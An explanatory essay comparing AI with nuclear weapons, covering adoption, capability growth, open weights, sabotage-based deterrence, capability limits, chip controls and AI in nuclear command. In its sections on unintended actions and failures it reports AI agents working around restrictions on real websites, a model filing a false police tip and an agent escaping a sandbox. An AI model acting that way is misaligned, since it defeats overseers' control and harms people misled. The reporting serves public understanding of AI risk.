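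The companies that build AI have gone furthest in using it. The American company Anthropic told investors that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a separate post that month, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The second figure is best treated as a rough guide, because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and the company sells Claude.

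AI also writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

AI has also spread quickly through mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

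Software and mathematics may be unusually easy fields for AI to enter. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and a computer can check many proofs. Hospitals and courts can't test answers as easily, and mistakes there hurt people. High figures for coding are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the economy will change as fast. But AI already does ordinary work in more fields than nuclear explosions ever did, even counting all 13 purposes that the Soviet programme explored.

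### The pace of improvement

Bombs became more powerful in two jumps and then stopped. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War had the force of less than ten tons of TNT, so the Hiroshima bomb was at least 1,500 times as powerful. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb, in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Yields peaked with the 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961, because armed forces had no use for larger explosions.

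AI has not reached a similar plateau. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. More computing power doesn't guarantee better models, but models have also been improving. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

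Test scores can exaggerate progress, because companies know which tests people watch. They are also a poor measure of AI's value to a business. Still, customers have obvious uses for a model that makes fewer mistakes or handles longer tasks, whereas hardly anyone needed a bomb bigger than 50 megatons.

AI can also help to build its own successors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the public version. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up its own development to some extent, though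 the Google DeepMind figures suggest that this is not yet true everywhere.

### Materials and copies

Fissile material limits how many countries can build a bomb. Every additional bomb needs more of it, and each bomb can be used only once. Someone who stole the complete design of a modern warhead would still need several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium.

Training a leading AI model also requires something scarce: tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Several of the works that Hatz reviews therefore compare chips to uranium. Chips are harder to detect, though, because they are not radioactive, and they have many harmless uses. Most importantly, running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

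Copying a trained model is easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a cheap disk, and a gigabit internet connection could transmit it in a little over two hours. Running it requires a powerful server, but a medium-sized business could buy or rent one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts this with the rare materials and complex infrastructure that fission requires.

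Some developers publish the weights of their AI models, and anyone can then download, copy and run these open-weight models. The developer can't recall them, even if people later find a dangerous use. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that in December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public models whose weights are secret. Nuclear weapons can't be copied this way. Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could test its first bomb, four years after the United States.

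This difference matters less for the largest systems. A group that downloads a model can run a few copies, while a company with a large data centre can run millions. The need for chips would therefore still limit dangers that come from huge numbers of agents working together, but it would not stop someone from making a biological weapon if one copy is enough to help them.

### States and companies

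Only governments own nuclear weapons. Private companies make many of the missiles, submarines and parts, but they cannot sell a warhead to the public or decide to fire one. The most advanced AI models belong mainly to companies, which decide what to build and when to release it, although governments can regulate them.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, sees one real similarity between nuclear weapons and AI. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of a leading AI company can make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. But a president who orders a strike chooses the target, and the missiles arrive within about half an hour. When a company releases a model, any serious harm comes later, when people the company may not know misuse it for things like cyberattacks or biological weapons.

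A nuclear-armed government ordinarily gains nothing by setting off a warhead, but an AI company earns more when more people use its model for more tasks. The company may also lose customers if a rival releases a better model first. These incentives have spread the benefits of AI quickly, along with any faults the models have. The risk of a bad reputation can restrain companies, because customers avoid products that embarrass them, but only for harms that customers notice and care about.

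### Actions nobody intended

A bomb has no goals, so it doesn't look for a way around its safety devices. Engineers can list the ways a switch might fail and add another as a backup. A bomb can still go off by accident, as nearly happened at Goldsboro in 1961, and its owners can misread a radar screen.

AI agents can find ways around restrictions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of Anthropic's smaller models submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its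 internal evaluations.

An AI agent that bypasses a restriction to continue a task can do the same damage whether or not it really wants anything. Its developers also cannot read its plans directly from its billions of parameters, the way an engineer can read the wiring of a bomb.

These incidents fell far short of catastrophe. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their makers' intentions had been low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. Safeguards would have been a more reassuring reason, because the models are still improving.

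### How large a change to expect

Many people in the AI industry expect a far larger transformation than any that nuclear weapons have caused. The philosopher Dan Williams sets out their reasoning in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). They expect that within a few years, AI systems will do most of the work of building better ones. This would speed up progress and soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Superintelligence might then fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view, partly because well-informed people with good forecasting records take it seriously.

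The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool like electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world, rather than something like a new species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

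Their argument depends on separating the stages between an invention and its effects. Researchers first develop a new method, such as a language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a program that helps people write code. People start to use the products, and finally organisations change how they work to take advantage of them. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Electricity is the classic example of how slow the later stages can be. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

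*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that AI's effects might arrive gradually and still be different in kind from those of earlier technologies. That is correct, so slow diffusion would not by itself rule out a very large transformation, though it would give people more time to prepare for one.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than any lack of ability in the models. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that the framework might no longer apply if AI began to improve itself rapidly, though he doesn't expect a single laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work suddenly. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about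 whether such self-improvement is coming soon, and whether it would remove the human delays or be slowed by them. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on this question.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude's share of research at Anthropic rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, much faster than factories took up electric motors. But Anthropic is an AI company with a strong incentive to use its own product, and it doesn't need a regulator's permission to change how its programmers work. At Google DeepMind, people have to steer most code changes, which is the kind of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. A good test of their view would be whether large hospitals, banks and government departments reorganise around AI within a few years or take decades.

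Both sides, however, expect AI to change daily life more than nuclear weapons have. Makrehchi observes that the bomb introduced a risk to civilisation while "median life continued". Even the sceptics compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed everyday life more than the bomb did.

### Comparing the odds of catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with those of humans. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

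Ord's nuclear estimate is compatible with a much higher chance of nuclear war. The median expert forecast is a 0.25 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that kills more than ten million people. At that rate, the chance over a century is about 22 per cent, and Ord's estimate would imply that about one such war in 200 would permanently ruin humanity's future.

In a long tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. Participants could read and answer each other's arguments. The expert figures below for each danger come from specialists in that danger.

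| Who | Event | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.1% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Experts | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | A tenth of humanity killed within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 2% |
| Experts | A tenth of humanity killed within five years, by 2100 | 8% | 12% |

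Everyone in the table thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to end humanity, by a factor of about 5 in the tournament and 100 in Ord's book. But the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. This makes sense because a nuclear war could easily kill hundreds of millions of people but would probably leave survivors, while a hostile AI might keep attacking after the first disaster.

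In a larger survey that covered only AI, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. AI researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting AI's effects on society, and a question that mentions extinction may prompt people to give it more than a negligible probability.

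The tournament's median forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Participants who misjudged the speed of progress may have misjudged the danger too. It is harder to say in which direction, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research but also provides better tools for it.

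The nuclear estimates rest on more evidence. Researchers know how many warheads exist and roughly what each one does, and they have 81 years of crises to study. AI has no comparable record, and studying a model from two years ago reveals little about the next one. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Within that range, AI would be anywhere from 11 to 900 times as dangerous as nuclear war, so it would still rank as the greater risk, but the factor of 100 would mean very little.

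The two risks also overlap. The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI changes the speed and scale of existing dangers, including nuclear ones. If an AI system misled officers during a crisis and they launched a nuclear attack, the deaths would count as harm from both AI and nuclear weapons.

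## Whether the causes of nuclear restraint would restrain AI

Fear, norms and scarce materials would probably all restrain AI less than the bomb. Governments could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, but they might not know when to act. AI has no norm as clear as the one against any nuclear explosion, and anyone who downloads a published model can largely avoid the effect of chip controls. AI may have one advantage over the bomb, because its small failures are common enough to learn from.

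### Threatening sabotage

Nuclear deterrence may discourage a government from using AI to attack a nuclear power, but it doesn't stop a government from building an AI so capable that its rivals could no longer defend themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could stop a government from building such an AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A country that rushes to build superintelligence might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. The rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. The researchers think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to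 sabotage.

A rival would probably begin by spying on the developer's staff and messages. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. After that it could openly launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Burying a large data centre would offer limited protection. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, construction could take three to five times as long as usual, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

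Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. The closest nuclear precedent is the Israeli and American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which also left outsiders knowing less about what Iran was doing.

The balance of gains and losses is also less favourable to deterrence with AI. Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is unlikely, because the loss would be far larger than the gain. A government might lose much less from a sabotaged AI project than it would gain from a successful one. Suppose that controlling the first superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a government and that it loses 10 if its project is wrecked. Sabotage would then need about a 99 per cent chance of success to deter the attempt. If rivals also threatened other things the government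 valued, raising its loss to 1,000, a 50 per cent chance would be enough. A government that feared losing control of the AI would value the attempt less and be easier to deter. Without that fear, MAIM may depend on threats of wider war, although Hendrycks and colleagues think that even missile attacks on data centres would probably be unnecessary.

Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cited in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), soon argued that the idea needed changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. One common objection is that nobody has said which projects would provoke sabotage. AI improves step by step, whereas a nuclear explosion is a single, unmistakable event. A data centre training a dangerous model can also look much like one answering customers' questions. A rival might therefore attack a harmless project or wait too long to attack a dangerous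 one.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that setting these thresholds is a "wicked" problem, one with no neat or final solution. They want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke each kind of response. They also suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help rivals avoid sabotaging ordinary AI services. AI systems might do the inspecting, because they could report only whether a developer's code complied, while a human inspector might learn its secrets. Placing data centres far from cities would limit deaths if an attack happened anyway.

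Another objection is that rivals may not see progress in time. A better training method might need no new building and be known to only a few dozen people. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in office messaging software is enough to spy on most AI companies. That may be true of companies, but a secret government project would probably be better protected.

Fast AI progress makes it harder to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, as MAIM proposes. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a rival that took a month to notice would miss ten months' worth of ordinary progress. Sabotage also can't destroy a model if its owner has hidden copies elsewhere. MAIM might deter a huge project that takes years to build in plain view, but it looks much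 less reliable against a fast, secret one.

### Where a norm could draw the line

More than a billion people use AI, so a norm against all use is out of the question. Each year without a nuclear attack made an attack harder to justify, whereas each year of ordinary AI use makes AI seem more normal. Any norm would have to rule out particular uses of AI, or AI above some level of ability.

The clearest limit on AI would be that no machine should decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. The rule is easy to state and most people would find a breach horrifying, but it covers only a tiny part of what AI does.

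A rule against fully automated AI research would cover more of the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish such research from research in which AI helps people, and they think humans would very probably lose control if a developer pursued full automation at full speed. The rule would be less clear-cut than "no nuclear weapons", though it sounds almost as simple, because a company could approach full automation gradually. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, and there is no obvious stopping point between a quarter and all of it. A company could also keep one person to approve the results and claim to be obeying the rule.

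The nuclear norm grew partly out of horror at Hiroshima and fear of fallout. Several scholars Hatz reviews point out that AI has produced no comparable shock and that countries disagree about its dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would keep to a voluntary pause once AI became dangerous, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking. Each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret.

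### The proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed a limit on how capable AI may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented limits as a way to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". AI companies would agree on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability, and could raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

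OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it always gives the correct word a one in ten chance, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. When the probabilities vary, the score uses their geometric mean, so a few very bad guesses can raise it sharply. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

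Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one of several measures and credits OpenAI for publishing scores that help its competitors. One reader he quotes prefers perplexity to a limit on computing power, because much of AI's recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect many of those gains, which a limit on chips would miss.

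Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but wrote that a complete scheme would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for things like solving problems and writing working code. Kaplan stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much a model has gained from that stage.

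Lawmakers had already run into a similar problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that laws on advanced AI largely assumed that models would improve through larger-scale pretraining. By then, companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A company could fully comply with a limit on perplexity and still make its models much more capable.

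The OpenAI proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a little harsh, since OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point and both companies have now published figures they used to keep secret. But Downes is right that the proposal does not yet commit anyone to stopping at a particular point.

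With those details filled in, the proposal would resemble an arms control treaty more than the nuclear taboo, because people are unlikely to feel horror at a model whose perplexity is slightly below the agreed limit. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was just as arbitrary, but inspections and data exchanges helped each side check the other. A capability limit would need similar checks, with outsiders directly testing the models on text the companies had not seen.

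### Chips and uranium

Nuclear weapons are a poor tool for most wars, but AI has many military uses. SIPRI reports that armed forces now routinely use AI to help choose targets. Lack of military value will therefore not restrain AI, so any restraint of this kind has to come from limited supply.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material. In a 2024 study that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Governments can license exports and record who owns the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips to include software that reports their location, which would make smuggling harder. Baker, in another study Hatz reviews, suggests that inspectors who concentrated on chips might face problems no worse than those nuclear inspectors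 have already handled.

Nuclear accounting is incomplete. SIPRI puts the world's stocks in 2025 at 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, and lists only 170 tonnes of the total, about 9 per cent, as safeguarded or monitored. Most of the rest belongs to countries that already have nuclear weapons. Controls on fissile material have mainly made it harder for new countries to build a bomb, and chip controls could be useful in the same way without covering every chip.

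Chips also lose their value much faster than uranium. Highly enriched uranium stays usable for far longer than any government will last. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would grow 39-fold in four years. A country that could buy no new chips would soon own a tiny share of the total. An embargo on chips can therefore weaken a country that already has a large stock, which an embargo on uranium can't do. But the embargo has to continue, because the country can catch up if it finds a new supplier.

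Open-weight models weaken these controls because the best of them is only about three months behind the best public models with secret weights. If that lag continues, keeping chips from a terrorist group that can still rent or buy a server would delay its access to a public model's abilities by only about three months. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

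The real gap is somewhat longer, because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Chip controls would still limit anyone who wanted to train a leading model or run millions of copies of an existing one. But to keep a dangerous ability away from small groups, governments would also have to persuade or require developers everywhere not to publish the weights of models that have it.

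### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the bomb. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had proposed an international agency that would control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The committee didn't think inspectors alone could prevent governments from secretly diverting material.

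The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June, adding punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards. To Moscow, the American plan meant opening the country to inspectors and giving up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

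Hatz summarises a 2021 history of the plan by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who blame its failure on the growing Cold War, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, American domestic politics and too much secrecy. They think secrecy can also harm AI policy by preventing officials from discussing problems properly and making rivals less willing to trust each other. But they find some encouragement in the period from 1944 to 1951, when powerful people seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A similar shock might briefly make ambitious agreements on AI possible, though Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case.

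In another study in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect countries to reject any AI agreement that makes a rival's lead permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by 1968 both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint.

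A club of countries that shared chips among themselves and denied them to China would have the same weakness as Baruch's plan. A common ceiling on capability would look fairer because countries that are behind could catch up to it, but for the same reason the leader would have more to lose by agreeing. The order of the steps would again be a problem, because China would be reluctant to open its data centres to inspectors before American companies had stopped at the ceiling.

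### Learning from failures

Governments have learned some lessons from nuclear close calls, such as the need for a direct line between Washington and Moscow. But serious incidents have been rare, and governments have often kept them secret. The crew of B-59, the Soviet submarine off Cuba, said nothing about their incident for more than 30 years.

AI systems fail much more often, and so far mostly without serious harm. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to contain it. According to Constantin, the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic restricted its internal tests after its models took unintended actions on real websites. It is encouraging that both companies acted on these warnings.

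Whether the world gets enough warnings depends on how dangerous each failure is. If each serious failure has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the first ten have about a 90 per cent chance of not causing one. At 30 per cent each, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. Early failures are also useful warnings only if they resemble later ones. A fix that stops a model from submitting a false tip to the police may not work on a model that can hide what it is doing.

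Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that developers can learn to control fully automated AI research by trial and error, because testing its later stages at full scale would risk the disaster the test is meant to prevent. They contrast this with the first nuclear explosion in 1945. Some physicists had feared that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said that any risk above three in a million was too high. Calculations put the risk lower, so the test went ahead.

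In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the lower of the two median answers was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, which is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit. Survey answers are much weaker evidence than a physics calculation, but no such calculation exists for AI.

AI failures could also be harder to contain because millions of copies of a model share the same faults. Companies increasingly use AI to check the work of other AI. If both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same mistake, like officers who all trust the same faulty screen.

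Better reporting would help. Ortega, in another work that Hatz reviews, studied how the nuclear power and aviation industries investigate accidents and near misses. Ortega recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report, so that they can't exclude an embarrassing failure afterward.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz groups the 43 works by whether they deal with the early history of nuclear technology, rivalry between states, international institutions or domestic safety rules. Many criticise the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". Uranium is easier to track than software that changes every few months, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for uranium.

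Hatz nevertheless thinks that nuclear history is useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, examples of what not to do, and precedents that make bold proposals easier to discuss. A model by Stafford and colleagues, which combines an arms race with a race for a patent, is a good example of the first. In the model, races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and work on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Nuclear history inspired the model, but the model's conclusions do not depend on AI being much like a bomb.

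Gibbons is more critical and thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. One comparison Gibbons criticises is with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the government needs more time to deal with AI's dangers, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

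Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, although they rely heavily on nuclear comparisons. They argue that satellites would easily spot a large compound in the American desert, and that China would try to stop the project instead of waiting to see who won. Toby Ord, in a 2022 study that Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the original Manhattan Project, and he expects the main ideas behind advanced AI to leak at a similar rate. Any lead would then be short, so a developer that put off safety work until the last moment would have little time to do it.

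These criticisms are persuasive, but they apply mainly to one misleading comparison. The history of the Baruch Plan is also a nuclear analogy, and it would have given policymakers a reason not to race for permanent dominance. Nuclear history is probably most useful for thinking about rivalry between governments. It helps much less with companies that release products to the public.

### How AI could weaken nuclear restraint

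AI could also make nuclear war more likely. The American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are adding AI to their nuclear command systems to process information faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). The Pentagon hopes this will give commanders a "decision advantage".

Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might one day reveal the positions of missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Submarines are still very hard to find, and AI may never change that. But a government that merely feared losing its submarines could put its forces on higher alert or be tempted to fire first in a crisis.

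False alarms could also become more dangerous. The Arms Control Association warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles and ground radar did not confirm it. A system that combined all the evidence into one high-confidence estimate might have hidden both clues from him.

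The effect could be large. In the earlier example, four people checked for an error, and each person after the first had a 50 per cent chance of repeating the mistake. The error got past all four 1.25 per cent of the time. If trust in the same software raises that 50 per cent chance to 80 per cent, the error gets past them about 5 per cent of the time.

AI might also prevent some false alarms, because it can compare readings from many sensors at once and detect when they conflict. If it analysed a warning in seconds, leaders would have more time to think. But they would gain nothing if their armed forces used the saved time to act sooner, and fear that the enemy's AI was faster would push them to do so.

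Most governments that have discussed the subject agree that people should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association considers this principle necessary but insufficient, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. For example, a president who has six minutes to choose from three options written by a computer would still technically be making the final decision.

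Trying to restrain AI by sabotage could add to the danger. If a data centre ran military systems as well as an AI project, its owner might mistake a cyberattack on the project for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. SIPRI already lists the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional missiles as one of the most destabilising military developments, and shared data centres could make nuclear and conventional systems even harder to tell apart.

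The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment to human control, preferably a binding one. It also suggests that they discuss automatic "firebreaks" in their command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Perhaps its most useful proposal is that they stop planning to retaliate within minutes of a warning, which would give people time to find out whether the warning was false.
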